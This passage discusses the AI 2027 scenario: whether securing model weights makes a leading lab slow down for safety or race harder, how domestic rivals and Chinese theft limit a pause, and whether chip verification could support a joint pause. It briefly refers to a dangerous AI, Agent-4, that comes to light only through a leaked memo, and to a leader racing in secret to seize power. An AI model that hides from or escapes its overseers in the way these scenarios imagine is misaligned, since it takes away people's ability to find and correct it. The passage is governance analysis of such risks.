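Whether security makes the leader more cautious depends on the leader knowing its lead is safe, taking the danger of its own AI seriously, and preferring to use extra time for safety rather than to extend its lead. The participant with the numerical example expected public pressure to push the leader toward caution, but worried more about a leader that raced in secret to seize power. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo, and the committee forms after the outcry. If OpenBrain had kept its secrets better, the committee's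 vote might never have happened.

The claim that security will speed up the race depends on assuming that leaders will try to extend their lead, or that rivals would rather attack than fall behind. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders mostly do try to extend their lead. They are fictional, but competition gives real companies similar incentives.

Domestic rivals can also limit how long a leader with secure weights can pause. In the scenario by Veld, OpenBrain's two American rivals are a month behind. If OpenBrain paused for three months, it would lose its lead to one of them no matter how well it had protected its weights from China. To prevent this, the pause would have to include those companies, through an agreement, regulation or a takeover like the one in the slowdown ending.

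Weight security matters most if the US pauses and China doesn't. The best US model would still be current months into a pause, so China could steal it then, catch up as soon as it had the copy running, and then pull ahead.

A joint pause depends less on who has the weights if each country can check that the other's chips are off. *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden datacenter with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. A stolen model would give a cheating country a better starting point, but not the chips to improve on it quickly. In the slowdown ending, engineers on both sides think in December 2027 that they could verify such an agreement, but neither government trusts the other enough to sign one.
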